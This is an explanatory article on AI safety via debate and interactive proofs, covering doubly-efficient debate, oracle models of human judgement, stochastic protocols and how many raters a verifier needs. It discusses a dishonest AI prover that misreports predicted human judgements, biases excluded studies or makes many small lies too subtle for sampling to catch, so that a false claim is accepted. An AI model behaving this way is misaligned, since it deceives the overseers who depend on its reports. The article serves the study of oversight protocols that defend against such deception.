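# Simulated and real human judgement in interactive proofs and debate

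## Interactive proofs, debate and human judgement as an oracle

An interactive proof is an exchange of messages in which a powerful but untrusted party, the prover, tries to convince a weak but reliable party, the verifier, that a claim is true. Computer scientists have studied such exchanges since the 1980s, mostly for mathematically precise claims. More recently, some AI safety researchers have applied the arrangement to the problem of how people can check the work of an AI system that knows more than they do. The system acts as the prover, and the people who train it set up a verifier that takes few resources to run.

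The truth of a theorem does not depend on anyone's opinion, but whether a contract is clear or a scientific study is badly designed depends on what competent people would say about it. To apply interactive proofs to such questions, the proposals therefore need a stand-in for human judgement. In theory, this is an oracle, a box that every party can question at will. In practice, no such oracle exists, so the AI systems guess what people would say, and only the verifier asks them.

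### Provers and verifiers

The textbook chapter *Interactive proofs* opens with three requirements that Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff set for a proof procedure in 1985. It must be possible to prove a true theorem and impossible to prove a false one. The third requirement is that the verifier's work be easy, though the prover may compute for any length of time.

In an example from Kreiker (2010), in *Complexity Theory*, a prover wants to convince a blind verifier that one sock is red and the other yellow. The prover says which sock is red, and the verifier takes that one in the right hand and the other in the left. The verifier then tosses a coin where the prover cannot see it, swaps the socks only if it lands heads, holds them out and asks whether they were swapped. The prover can see the answer if the colours differ, but otherwise has to guess and is right half the time. A cheating prover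 therefore passes twenty rounds with probability 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million.

The two parts of this guarantee are called completeness and soundness. Completeness means that an honest prover defending a true claim convinces the verifier with high probability (here, with certainty). Soundness means that the verifier accepts a false claim only with low probability, however clever the prover is. The blind verifier gets both with a few coin tosses, and learns something that would have been impossible to discover alone.

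The method applies to far more than socks. In 1992 Adi Shamir proved that a verifier with a reasonable amount of time can check any claim that a computer could settle with a reasonable amount of memory, even if the computation would take an astronomically long time. The verifier does this by questioning a sufficiently powerful prover. Computer scientists write the theorem as IP = PSPACE. "Reasonable" here means polynomial, so the time or memory grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input.

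### Debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei, all then at OpenAI, proposed in *AI safety via debate* (2018) replacing the single prover with two set against each other. Irving told Quanta Magazine, for its article *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, that the idea grew out of Christiano's work on breaking a hard question into easier ones. In a debate, successive arguments break the question down.

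The debate proposal starts by sorting tasks into levels of difficulty. At the lowest level, a person can demonstrate the task to a machine. At the next, a person cannot perform the task but can recognise when it is done well, such as a backflip by an oddly shaped robot. The level above that covers answers with flaws too subtle for a person to notice unaided. A second AI system might point out the flaw, but its criticism may also be flawed, and so on. Irving and colleagues put debate at the highest level.

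In the debate game, both provers see a question and each states an answer, possibly the same one. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, after which a human judge reads the exchange and decides who said the most true and useful things. The game is zero-sum, meaning that whatever one prover gains the other loses, and training pushes each of them to win as often as possible. Developers would train the provers by self-play, in which a model improves by playing against copies of itself, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did at Go. After training, a user can take a prover's opening answer and skip the debate.

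The expectation that the honest debater will win rests on a claim by Irving and colleagues that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They treat this as an empirical matter, to be settled separately for each setting. Their example is a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped there would side with Bob. Alice replies that the passport will not arrive in time, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes two weeks. The exchange continues until one side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. The possible points and counterpoints form a huge tree, but the judge sees only one path through it, along which each debater has reason to choose the reply that most damages the other's case.

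A counting problem shows how much work a judge can save by following a single path. Suppose Alice claims to know how many prime numbers there are below some enormous number. She must also give the count for the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is wrong too, and Bob picks a half he says is wrong. Alice splits that half in the same way, and they continue until they are arguing about one number, which the judge can test. For a range of 2ⁿ numbers this takes about n rounds, and apart from the final test the judge only adds and subtracts. Irving and colleagues prove more generally that, with optimal play and a judge that runs in polynomial time, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, the same class that Shamir's theorem covers.

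"AI Safety via Debate" also reports a small experiment on images of handwritten digits. Two provers saw the whole image and argued for different digits by revealing one pixel at a time. The judge saw only the revealed pixels. With six random pixels, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When the provers chose the six pixels in debate, and the lying prover had to commit to one false digit from the start, the honest prover won on 88.9% of the images. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. The judge was an image classifier, so the result is no evidence about people. Before each move, the provers also searched through 10,000 possible continuations and consulted the judge on how each would end, which they could never do with a human judge.

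Whether people would judge as well was left for later work. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda published a few months later, called the first results promising but asked for evidence on whether truth keeps its advantage on questions where the facts are hard to check, and whether people can judge accurately when the debaters are better than them at persuasion and deceit.

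### A judge that nobody can write down

The 2018 theorem does not cover human judges. To prove it, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a program, which they can choose to suit the problem. This is harmless for questions about prime numbers, because programs can test whether a number is prime. But there is no program for deciding whether a reader would find a paragraph misleading.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, address this with the oracle machine, a device from the theory of computation. A Turing machine, the usual mathematical model of a computer, reads and writes symbols on a tape according to fixed rules. An oracle machine is a Turing machine that can also write a question, called a query, on its tape as a string of bits z and receive the answer O(z) in a single step. The oracle O is a function that assigns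 0 ("no") or 1 ("yes") to every possible query of a given length. The machine receives only the answer, with no information about where it came from.

The oracle model suits human judgement rather well. A lawyer can usually say quickly whether a given clause is ambiguous, but cannot write down rules that would give the same verdict on every possible clause, so the only way to get the lawyer's judgement is to ask. People also disagree with one another and with themselves, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues have a second version in which the oracle is random and might, for example, return "yes" to a particular query three times in four. Their oracle also covers other things that a program can consult but does not contain, such as search results or sensor readings. The machine that consults the oracle represents a set of instructions in ordinary language, only some of which call for judgement.

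Treating human judgement as a black box has a drawback, because some theorems, including IP = PSPACE, do not hold in general when the computation can consult an arbitrary oracle. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recover efficient checking by making provers compete.

### The contract nobody can afford to read

Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the example of a language model that drafts laws or contracts. Such a text refers to things in the world, and its meaning is whatever human readers, in the worst case a court, take it to be. Small mistakes can matter a lot, and one case they cite is a misplaced comma that cost the US government $38.4 million. A developer training such a model would therefore like to know whether every passage in each draft it produces is right. The only direct way to find out is to pay experts to read the whole draft, which yields a single training example.

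For example, if a contract had 500 clauses and training used 10,000 drafts, experts would have to read five million clauses to check everything. Brown-Cohen and colleagues want a procedure in which a rater (a real person whose answer the verifier obtains) sees the same small number of sentences from each draft, however long the contract is.

In their simplest protocol, prover A writes a transcript, a step-by-step record of the work that includes every query to the oracle and the answer A claims for it. For example, the transcript might say that a competent lawyer would find clause 214 unambiguous, and that the definition in clause 3 covers subcontractors. Prover B looks for a mistake and points to one step. The verifier checks only that step. If it is the query about clause 214, the verifier puts that query to a human rater. A wins if the rater's answer matches the transcript, and otherwise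 B wins. Using one rater query per draft reduces the five million readings to 10,000.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this kind of debate doubly-efficient because it limits the work of both the honest prover and the verifier. The honest prover must run in polynomial time, and the verifier must do far less work, ideally with a constant number of oracle queries. The 2018 model put no limit on the provers' computing power, which favoured the honest prover. In slides on the work, Brown-Cohen and colleagues list this among the weaknesses of the older theory, along with its failure to address noise in human judgement and exactly how many judgements a debate uses.

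Completeness and soundness carry over, except that soundness now depends on an honest B. When A's claim is true, an honest A must persuade the verifier with some probability c greater than one half, whatever B does and however much computing power B has. When the claim is false, an honest B must hold A's probability of success down to some s below one half, again whatever A does and however much computing power A has. The blind verifier in the socks example could catch a cheat using only a coin, but here the verifier reads too little to catch one alone and needs B to find the bad step.

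### Who asks, who answers and who pays

In the formal definition, A, B and the verifier all query the same oracle, and each query takes one step. A developer who trains real models cannot arrange this. Prover A may need a judgement on every clause of every draft, and B has to check the same clauses to find a mistake, so having people answer both provers' queries would require the large number of human judgements that the protocol is meant to avoid. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore interpret an oracle query in two ways, depending on who makes it.

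| Who asks | Who answers in the theory | Who answers in training | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prover A or B | The oracle | The model itself, by predicting what a rater would say | The developer, in computing time only |
| Verifier | The oracle | A real rater | The developer, with one human rating for each query |

The model answers a prover's query by predicting what a person would say, based on what it learned about people before and during training. Only the verifier's queries go to a person, so the number of human answers needed for training equals the number of queries the verifier makes, even if the provers make millions.

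The second row applies only during training. When a user later gives the trained model a task, the two provers still debate, but no rater takes part, and the user trusts A's output as long as B does not point out a flaw. The 2018 proposal would have reduced human judging during training as well. Because human time is expensive, Irving and colleagues suggested training another model to predict the judge's verdict and letting it decide most debates. They thought this model could be less capable than the debaters, assuming that judging a debate is easier than taking part in one. They also proposed showing some debates to both the model and a person to measure how closely the two agree.

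## How provers predict human answers

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate their protocols with the example of a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine improves learning in college students. The researcher writes a plan for a meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier studies, and has a language model carry out the plan. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a later post about the same work, treats the plan as the oracle machine and the existing scientific literature as its input. The plan's instructions need different kinds of work, and a verifier could check them in different ways.

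| Instruction | What it takes to carry out | How a verifier could check one disputed step |
|---|---|---|
| Search for studies on caffeine and learning in college students | A search | Repeat the search |
| Leave out studies with clear methodological flaws | A human judgement on each study | Ask a rater about one study |
| Keep only randomised controlled trials that measure final exam performance after at least six weeks of intervention | Facts from each study | Read the relevant passage |
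| Pool the results with a random effects model, which lets the true effect vary between studies | A calculation | Redo one step of the calculation |
| Look for the sources of that variation with meta-regression | A calculation | Redo one step of the calculation |

Only the instruction about flaws plainly calls for human judgement. No formula determines whether a flaw is clear, so the model has to predict what a competent reader would say. If the search found 300 studies, this instruction alone would require 300 human answers. In general, a task of T steps can require up to T human answers, because the machine can make a new query at every step.

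### Predictions in place of answers

A model trained on a lot of human writing can often predict what a reader would say about a study with no control group. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect such predictions to improve during self-play. This is probably because training rewards accuracy. When the provers disagree about what a rater would say and the verifier consults one, the prover with the better prediction wins.

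The theory makes the strong assumption that these predictions are accurate, but it does not assume that the provers report them honestly. A prover may correctly predict that readers would find a study sound and still write that they would find it flawed, if leaving the study out helps it win the debate. Each reported prediction is therefore a claim that the other prover can challenge.

### Why predictions need an opponent

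In a simpler arrangement, the researcher gives the plan to one model, has it predict the human answer wherever the plan calls for one, and reads the conclusion at the end. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* finds no clear reason to trust the result unless someone checks every predicted answer, which would take the human effort that the predictions were supposed to save.

Spot checks do not solve the problem in general. Suppose the model makes 300 predictions about flaws, one of them is false, and the conclusion depends on it. A developer who puts ten randomly chosen queries to raters has a one in thirty chance of including the false one. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), a paper on checking a single prover, describes the extreme case, in which the oracle's answers are random and the output is right only if every answer is right. A verifier working with one prover would then have to check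 them all. Spot checks can still work for computations that tolerate a few wrong answers.

The post uses Robert Moses as a real example of how much can depend on a few words. Moses never held elected office, but he drafted laws for New York State. According to Robert Caro's biography *The Power Broker*, he included a few phrases that gave him enormous power, and the legislators who sponsored and voted for these laws did not realize how much power they were giving him. A reader who sampled a few clauses would probably have missed the important ones. The post's remedy is to involve an "anti-Robert Moses", someone with equal legal skill who works against him, which is prover B's role in a debate.

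### The protocol step by step

The protocol from the contract example treats human judgement as deterministic, so a given query always gets the same answer. Prover A argues that the answer to the whole question is yes, and prover B argues that it is no. In the literature review, "yes" could mean that the pooled results show a benefit from caffeine.

The transcript is a list of T entries, one for each step of the computation, and the last is the final answer. Each entry depends on a limited number of earlier ones. For example, the decision to leave out study 57 may depend only on the predicted judgement of that study. The debate has three steps.

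1. A carries out the plan and writes the whole transcript, including the predicted answers.
2. B names one entry that is supposedly wrong, along with the earlier entries on which it depends.
3. The verifier reads those entries and checks the one that B named, by asking a rater if it is a predicted answer and by redoing the step if it is not. A wins if the entry is correct, and otherwise B wins.

In the literature review, A has to list everything needed to show that each instruction was followed correctly, including text from the studies. In the entry for study 57, A might quote the passage on how the researchers recruited students and predict that a competent reader would see a clear flaw. In the next entry, A would exclude the study. If B predicts that a reader would see no such flaw, B names the entry containing A's prediction. The rater then answers a question about study 57 without having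 to read about the other 299 studies. If B disputes the pooled average instead, the verifier redoes a piece of arithmetic without a rater.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the method as a type of process-based feedback, in which supervisors judge the reasoning behind an answer as well as the answer. The rater gives feedback on one step, but A has to write every step without knowing which one B will pick.

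This is called a protocol with cross-examination. The provers and the verifier may question separate copies of either prover that cannot communicate with each other, and the verifier may read only selected parts of the transcript. A developer can create the copies by running the same language model several times, or by removing earlier messages from its context. The deterministic protocol needs only selective reading, but questioning separate copies becomes important when human answers are random.

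### Why the honest prover wins

Completeness is easy to prove. If the correct answer is yes, an honest A carries out the plan and writes down what happens. Every ordinary step follows from the entries before it, and every predicted answer matches what the rater would say. Whichever entry B names, the verifier will find it correct, so A wins with certainty.

For soundness, suppose the correct answer is no. The true transcript ends in "no", but A needs one that ends in "yes", so A's transcript must differ from the true one somewhere. The first entry that differs must be a mistake, because it depends only on earlier entries, which are correct. An honest B can find this entry by carrying out the plan and comparing the result with A's transcript. When B names it, the verifier finds the mistake and A loses, again with certainty.

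B has to choose the entry containing the original false prediction. If A wrongly leaves out study 57 and then averages the remaining results correctly, the average differs from the true one, but the arithmetic contains no error. A verifier who checked only the average would side with A.

The published protocol leaves implicit what happens if a dishonest A writes a correct transcript that ends in "no" but still claims that the answer is yes. B would then have no wrong step to name. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) includes a rule for this case in a closely related protocol. B can point to the final output, and A loses if it contradicts A's claim. B can also accept the transcript after finding nothing wrong with it.

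These proofs also show that arguing honestly for the correct answer earns the most in training. A's payoff is the probability that the verifier accepts, and B's is one minus that probability. An honest prover on the correct side always wins, however much computing power its opponent has, so it earns the maximum payoff of 1. A particular training run could still fail to find the honest strategy, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues claim only that successful training should produce a model that can argue honestly for the correct answer.

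### What each party pays

Theorem 5.3 of Brown-Cohen and colleagues states the costs. It covers every yes-or-no problem that an oracle machine can settle in T steps with queries l bits long:

- Each honest prover needs time O(T log T).
- The verifier needs time O(l log T).
- The verifier makes O(1) queries to the oracle.

Here O(...) is the standard notation for "at most a constant multiple of" and is unrelated to the oracle O. O(1) therefore means at most a fixed number that does not grow with the task. In this protocol, that number is one.

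The prover's time bound is close to the time needed to do the task itself. An honest prover carries out the T steps once, and simulating each step takes time proportional to log T because the prover must track the machine's position on its tape. The verifier reads at most about l entries, since a query is l bits long, and needs about log T bits to locate each entry.

For a task of a million steps, log₂ T is about 20. Doubling the task to two million steps roughly doubles the honest prover's work. The verifier's bound rises by about 5 per cent, because log₂ T increases to 21, and the number of rater queries does not change.

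The provers' queries to the oracle add only computing time. A might predict the answers to a million questions and B might make another million predictions to check them, but at most one of these questions reaches a rater.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* says supervision should give the models the same incentives they would have if human judgement were unlimited. One human answer can be enough to do this. A would lose for any false prediction if raters checked every entry in the transcript, and with an honest and capable B, A loses for the same false prediction after a single check.

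A person may also have to read the transcript, and the number of rater queries leaves out that work. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2026) count it separately, as the number of bits the verifier has to read. They replace the oracle machine with a circuit, a network of simple logic gates that each combine two bits into one. A writes down the output of every gate, and B names a gate whose output is wrong. For a circuit with s gates, the verifier reads log s bits to identify the gate B named, one bit for the output A claimed, and two bits for the gate's inputs. The total is log s + 3, or about 23 bits for a circuit with a million gates.

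The verifier must also read at least log n bits if the correct answer depends on every bit of an n-bit input. It must be able to look at any of those bits, and a verifier that reads q bits, choosing each based on the earlier ones, has fewer than 2^q possible places to look. For a million-bit input the minimum is about 20, which leaves little room for improvement when the circuit is not much larger than its input. These figures count only the bits read, because the model has no separate oracle for human judgement and does not limit the provers' computing power.

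### Halving the computation

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also have a protocol without cross-examination, which works best for tasks that need little memory. A describes snapshots of the computation, called configurations, instead of writing a full transcript. Each configuration contains everything in the machine's memory at one moment. For the literature review, it might contain the list of studies kept so far and some running totals.

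A first claims that the computation goes from its starting point to a "yes" in T steps, and gives a snapshot of it halfway through. If the claim is false, at least one half of the computation must contain an error. B says which half is wrong, A gives the snapshot in the middle of that half, and they continue until a single step remains. (The published listing of the protocol sends the provers into the half that B did not dispute. This is evidently a slip, because the proof works only if they follow the error.) A computation of a million steps takes about 20 rounds. The verifier checks that each snapshot is valid and then checks the final step, querying the rater once if that step calls for human judgement.

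An honest A can run the computation once and supply whichever snapshots the debate requires. An honest B has to rerun the disputed part in each round, starting from A's snapshots. Because the disputed part halves every time, B's total stays below 2T steps.

Theorem 5.1 gives the resulting bounds for a computation that uses memory S. The honest provers again need time O(T log T), and the verifier again makes O(1) queries, but the verifier's time is now O(S log T) because it has to read about log T snapshots, each of size S. If the computation must store nearly everything it has done, S is close to T and the verifier saves little or no time. The bound for cross-examination does not depend on S, since the verifier goes straight to the disputed entry.

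Even so, the halving protocol compares well with what one prover can achieve. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite a single-prover protocol by Reingold, Rothblum and Rothblum whose time bound grows with the square of S, and say that nobody knows whether this can be reduced to S, up to logarithmic factors. That protocol is also much more complicated and relies on theorems that fail when the computation consults an oracle.

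### When the prover also writes the plan

So far the researcher has supplied the plan for the literature review. The researcher could instead ask only whether caffeine improves learning in college students, and let the model write the plan, justify its steps and carry it out. Complexity theorists would call the plan and its justification a witness, meaning a proposed solution that someone else can check.

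A writes the witness before the debate begins. The machine then has two instructions: to check that every step of the plan and its justification is clearly correct, and to execute the plan. The check adds many more queries to human judgement, because someone has to decide what counts as clearly correct. A also predicts the answers to these queries and writes them in the transcript. B can now object to a bad choice of method as well as to a mistake in applying it. For example, B could dispute A's prediction that a competent reader would accept six weeks as long enough for a trial.

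The verifier still makes at most one query, and its time bound has the same form as before. But the bound on the honest prover's time treats the witness as given, so it covers checking and executing a plan but not finding a good one, which could be the hardest part. This gap does not affect soundness, because if no plan would pass the checks, the true transcript ends in "no" whatever plan a dishonest A proposes, and an honest B can find the mistake.

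Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider problems of this type arguably the most important for safety, because they include the case where a model proposes a plan and argues at length that it will have the desired outcome. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), which develops the theory further, also focuses mainly on them.

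## How the verifier asks real raters

In the protocol described so far, every reader gives the same answer about study 57, so one rater can settle the dispute. But real readers disagree about what counts as a clear methodological flaw, so if the verifier asked only one, an honest A could lose because that rater was unusually lenient. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore designed another protocol, in which the verifier asks many raters and A predicts how their opinions will divide.

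### Human judgement as a random draw

Brown-Cohen and colleagues model a human judgement as the answer a randomly chosen person gives to a question. Each answer is independent of earlier ones. Developers already treat ratings this way in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's comparisons of its outputs.

This makes the plan for the literature review a random computation as well. Two runs may leave out different studies and reach different conclusions. The theorem requires only that the plan end in "yes" with probability above 2/3 when the correct answer is yes, and below 1/3 when it is no. It does not cover plans that end in "yes" with probability between 1/3 and 2/3.

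### The protocol with random answers

A claims that the plan ends in "yes" with probability at least 2/3, and B disputes this. The debate goes through the T steps in order, and every step takes the same form:

1. A states the probability that the next entry in the transcript is "yes", given the earlier entries on which it depends. If the step needs no judgement, this probability is 0 or 1.
2. A and B together flip a coin weighted by A's probability, and the result becomes the entry.
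3. B lets the debate continue, or stops it on the ground that A's probability is wrong.
4. If B stops the debate, the verifier puts the query to r raters and compares the share who say "yes" with A's number. A wins if the two are close enough, and otherwise B wins.

If B stops the debate at a step that needs no judgement, the verifier redoes the step instead of asking raters. If B never stops the debate, A wins when the last entry is "yes".

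The entry has to be a definite "yes" or "no" because later steps build on it. If A chose it alone, A could state an accurate probability for every doubtful study and then leave out exactly the studies that hurt its case. So each prover supplies a random number between 0 and 1, and they keep only the fractional part of the sum. The entry is "yes" if the result is no larger than A's probability. For study 57, suppose A's probability is 3/4 and the random numbers are 0.62 and 0.81. The sum is 1.43, so the result is 0.43. This is less than 3/4, so the entry is "yes, flawed" and the study is left out.

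The result is fair as long as one prover picks its number at random without knowing the other's. Cross-examination ensures this, because the numbers come from separate copies of the provers that cannot see each other's answers. B also cannot escape an unlucky flip by stopping the debate, because the verifier would then test A's probability, and B would lose if it was accurate.

Suppose B thinks that far fewer than 75 per cent of readers would call study 57 flawed, and stops the debate. The verifier shows the raters the relevant passage and asks whether the study has the flaw that A described. A wins if about 75 per cent say it does. A loses if 55 per cent say so, even though most raters agree that the study is flawed, and also loses if 90 per cent say so, because A's number was wrong in both cases.

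### Small lies that add up

If A is dishonest, it could shift every probability slightly in its favour. Each shift might be too small to detect by sampling raters, but thousands of shifts together could change the final answer.

Suppose, for example, that the plan for the 500-clause contract approves a draft only if, for every clause, a randomly chosen reader finds nothing wrong. If 99.7 per cent of readers would accept any given clause, the plan approves the draft about 22 per cent of the time. If A falsely claims that 99.9 per cent would accept each clause, the figure rises to about 61 per cent. Among 1,000 raters, the expected number of objections to a clause is three at the true rate and one at the rate A claims, and chance alone could easily produce such a gap.

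Brown-Cohen and colleagues deal with this by restricting the theorem to plans that are not too sensitive. Let M be the machine that carries out the plan, O the true oracle and O′ any other oracle. M is K-Lipschitz at O if, for every input,

|P(M says yes using O) − P(M says yes using O′)| < K × (the largest difference between O and O′ on any query).

The difference on a query is how far apart the two oracles' probabilities of answering "yes" are. If K is 2, for example, and no prediction is off by more than one percentage point, the probability of the final answer moves by less than two points. Every plan of T steps satisfies the condition for some K proportional to T, but the theorem is useful only when K is much smaller.

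Averages are robust in this sense. A plan that picks one of the 300 studies at random and uses one reader's verdict has a K of about 1, because its probability of returning "yes" is the average over the studies. At the other extreme, Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention the XOR of many answers, which depends on whether the number of "yes" answers is odd or even, so changing a single answer reverses it. They argue that asking for such a statistic is hardly meaningful, since any practical survey has small errors, and these would ruin the result even if people answered every question.

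The contract plan is a harder case for this defence, because it is sensible to want every clause to be right. Its K is at least 190, since a shift of 0.2 points moves the outcome by 38. A developer could bring K below 30 by having three readers judge each clause and following the majority, but that would somewhat change the question being answered.

K also depends on how divided people are. In a simple majority vote over 300 answers, K is about 2 if 90 per cent of people agree on every question, because the predictions would have to be badly wrong to change the result. If opinion is almost evenly split, K is about 13 and grows with the square root of the number of answers.

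### What the theorem guarantees

Theorem 6.2 of Brown-Cohen and colleagues covers every yes-or-no problem that a K-Lipschitz machine can settle in T steps with queries l bits long:

- Each honest prover needs time O(K²T log T).
- The verifier needs time O(K² + l log T).
- The verifier makes O(K²) queries to the oracle.

The completeness is 3/5, meaning that an honest A defending a true claim wins at least 60 per cent of the time. The soundness is 2/5, meaning that a dishonest A defending a false claim wins at most 40 per cent of the time. The number of ratings still does not grow with the length of the task, provided that K does not.

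The number of raters grows with K² because of sampling error. If K doubles, the same small lie can change the plan's result twice as much, so the verifier needs twice the precision. A survey's error shrinks with the square root of the number of people asked, so doubling the precision takes four times as many raters.

An honest prover no longer wins with certainty, partly because the plan itself is random. Even if both provers follow the rules, a plan that should end in "yes" may do so only slightly more than two times in three. For a false claim, the plan ends in "yes" with probability at most 1/3. The proof adds 1/150 for small errors in A's probabilities, 1/25 mainly for unlucky samples of raters, and 1/50 for an honest B stopping the debate by mistake, which brings the bound to 2/5.

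A developer could get a more reliable verdict by repeating the debate and taking the majority outcome. With 101 debates, an honest side that wins each one with probability 3/5 would win the majority about 98 per cent of the time. This repetition is unnecessary for training, because honesty has the higher expected reward as long as it wins more often than it loses.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also formalised the theorem in Lean 4, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Irving (2023), in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, announced the code to other Lean users and called the theorem "fairly simple" and the paper "just a baby step". The mathematician Kevin Buzzard asked whether "completeness 3/5 and soundness 3/5" were marks out of five. Irving replied that they were probabilities of success, and that all that mattered was that they were above one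 half. (Soundness is 3/5 here because the Lean version counts B's chance of winning against a false claim instead of A's.)

In the Lean version, an outside source of randomness replaces the provers' joint coin flip. According to the code's Reservoir page, *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, the Lean version also counts only oracle queries as running time, and it makes the theorem slightly stronger by applying the Lipschitz condition to one input at a time.

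### Twenty million ratings for one dispute

The constant in O(K²) is very large. Brown-Cohen and colleagues set d = 150K, rounded up to a whole number, and have the verifier draw r = 192d² ln 100 samples. A loses if the raters' share differs from A's number by 1/(4d) or more.

For K = 1, this makes d = 150 and r = 192 × 22,500 × 4.605, or about 20 million ratings. The tolerance is 1/600, which allows for two errors of up to 1/1,200 each, one in an honest A's prediction and one in the sample of raters. In the dispute about study 57, A wins only if the share of raters who see the flaw is between about 74.83 and 75.17 per cent.

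| Plan | K | Tolerance | Ratings for one dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reader's verdict on a randomly chosen study | 1 | 1/600 | 20 million |
| Majority vote over 300 answers, 90 per cent agreement | 2 | 1/1,200 | 80 million |
| Majority vote over 300 answers, opinion almost evenly split | 13 | 1/7,800 | 3.4 billion |
| Approve a contract only if readers accept all 500 clauses | 190 | 1/114,000 | 720 billion |

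The honest provers need even more samples, because they have to be right at every step. The proof has each of them draw 192d² log(100T) samples per step. With K = 1 and T = 10,000, this is about 60 million samples per step and 600 billion for the whole debate. Only a model could supply that many, and in practice it would probably output a probability directly instead of simulating 60 million people.

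With these constants, the protocol saves human work only on enormous tasks. People could carry out a 10,000-step plan themselves by answering at most 10,000 questions, and a single run would give the right answer with probability above 2/3. Settling one dispute in the debate takes about 2,000 times as many answers. For K = 1, the protocol uses fewer ratings than carrying out the plan directly only if the plan needs more than 20 million judgements. Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that, in general, the savings are non-trivial if K grows more slowly than the square root of T. A close majority vote over T answers does not meet this condition, because its K grows at the same rate as the square root of T. But a debate that B never stops needs no ratings, so the average number of ratings per debate in training could be much lower than the number needed to settle a dispute.

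The proof also uses larger constants than it needs. If K is 1, A has to shift its probabilities by about 17 percentage points to raise a false claim's chance of success from 1/3 to 1/2, so a tolerance of 1/600 is far stricter than necessary. The same proof works with d = 20K, which reduces the number of ratings from 20 million to about 350,000. An honest A then still wins at least 59 per cent of the time, and an honest B at least 55 per cent. The proof also bounds the sampling error with a rather loose inequality, a Chernoff bound. Using Hoeffding's inequality instead reduces the number of ratings further, to about 59,000.

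The constants in the Lean proof differ from the published ones, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues advise readers to trust the Lean ones if in doubt. The 20 million figure is therefore not a reliable estimate of how many ratings a dispute needs. Even 59,000 ratings would be far too many for a routine training example, and the number grows with K² whatever the constant.

The verifier needs a large sample mainly to detect small lies. If A says 3/4 and the true share is 1/4, the share among twenty raters would be closer to 1/4 than to 3/4 more than 98 per cent of the time. A developer could therefore catch large lies with a small sample, but the theorem would not then rule out a prover that learned to keep each lie small.

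### Are ratings independent draws?

The theorem and these sample sizes assume that each rating is an independent draw from the population. In practice, developers hire a limited pool of raters, and each answers many questions.

The number of different raters matters even for a single dispute. If 1,000 people supplied 20 million ratings by answering the same question repeatedly, the result would show very precisely what those 1,000 people think. As an estimate of what people in general think, it would typically be off by about 1.4 percentage points, eight times the tolerance of 1/600. One solution is to define the oracle as the judgement of a fixed panel. If the panel has 1,000 members who always give the same answer to the same question, the verifier can find the exact share by asking each of them once. The guarantee would then apply only to the panel's opinion, and the provers would have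 to predict its members' answers instead of the public's.

Researchers who evaluate AI models usually collect three to five ratings for each item, such as a comment rated for toxicity, and keep the majority answer. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, studied how to divide a fixed budget between more items and more raters per item. They simulated ratings based on five real datasets and checked how reliably an evaluation could distinguish a better model from a worse one. According to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds*, an evaluation generally needed more than ten raters per item to capture the range of opinion, though about 1,000 ratings in total could be enough.

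The best division was many items with a few raters each when the evaluation only compared a model with the majority answer, and fewer items with many more raters each when it measured how opinions were spread. The stochastic protocol needs information about the spread, because A has to predict the share of raters who say "yes" and not just the majority answer. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) also found, using seven datasets, that spending a fixed budget on as many as 100 responses per item could make results more reproducible.

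Neither result shows that ten or even 100 raters are enough to settle a dispute under Theorem 6.2. Errors on individual items partly cancel out when an evaluation averages over many items, but a dispute in a debate depends on one item. If 75 per cent of all raters would say "yes" to that item, about 98 per cent of random samples of ten raters will contain between five and ten who say "yes". With 100 raters, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points either way.

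These studies also treated the ratings of different items as independent. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) dropped that assumption in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*. They resampled real ratings while keeping track of who gave each one, and again tested whether an evaluation could distinguish a model that matched human answers from one with some of its answers changed at random. In one dataset, 17,280 people had rated 107,620 social media comments in batches of 20. The evaluation needed 500 ratings to detect the worse model by its accuracy when the simulation ignored the batches, and 2,500 when the simulation kept each batch together with its raters.

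The number of raters per item often rose as well. For a measure of how far the models' answers differed from the human distribution, it rose from 9 to 20 on the social media comments. On a set of 350 chatbot conversations, all rated by the same 123 people, it rose from 40 to 100. A developer who trains debaters with the same raters for months should expect a similar problem, because asking those raters more questions does not average out biases that affect all their answers.

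Some projects measure disagreement before deciding how many raters to hire. *PainterBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests language models' creativity through drawings, first ran a pilot with 30 drawings to see how closely raters agreed. It then calculated how many ratings were needed for the average to reach a reliability of at least 0.75, with a limit of 25 per drawing, and settled on 12 for each question. A debate verifier could also vary the number of raters with the query, although it would need much greater precision than a benchmark.

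### Bits read and questions asked

In their 2026 work on how much a verifier has to read, Brown-Cohen and colleagues use "query" to mean looking at one bit rather than asking a rater. They call the smallest number of bits needed to settle a problem its debate query complexity.

Their main theorem is that a problem belongs to PSPACE/poly exactly when debate can settle it with O(log n) queries, where n is the length of the input. PSPACE/poly is PSPACE with a limited amount of fixed advice for each input length. To prove one direction, they start with an ordinary debate, whose verifier may need to read all of it, and apply their circuit protocol to that verifier's computation. A new verifier then has to check only the one gate that B names. It reads O(log n) bits, because the computation has at most polynomially many gates.

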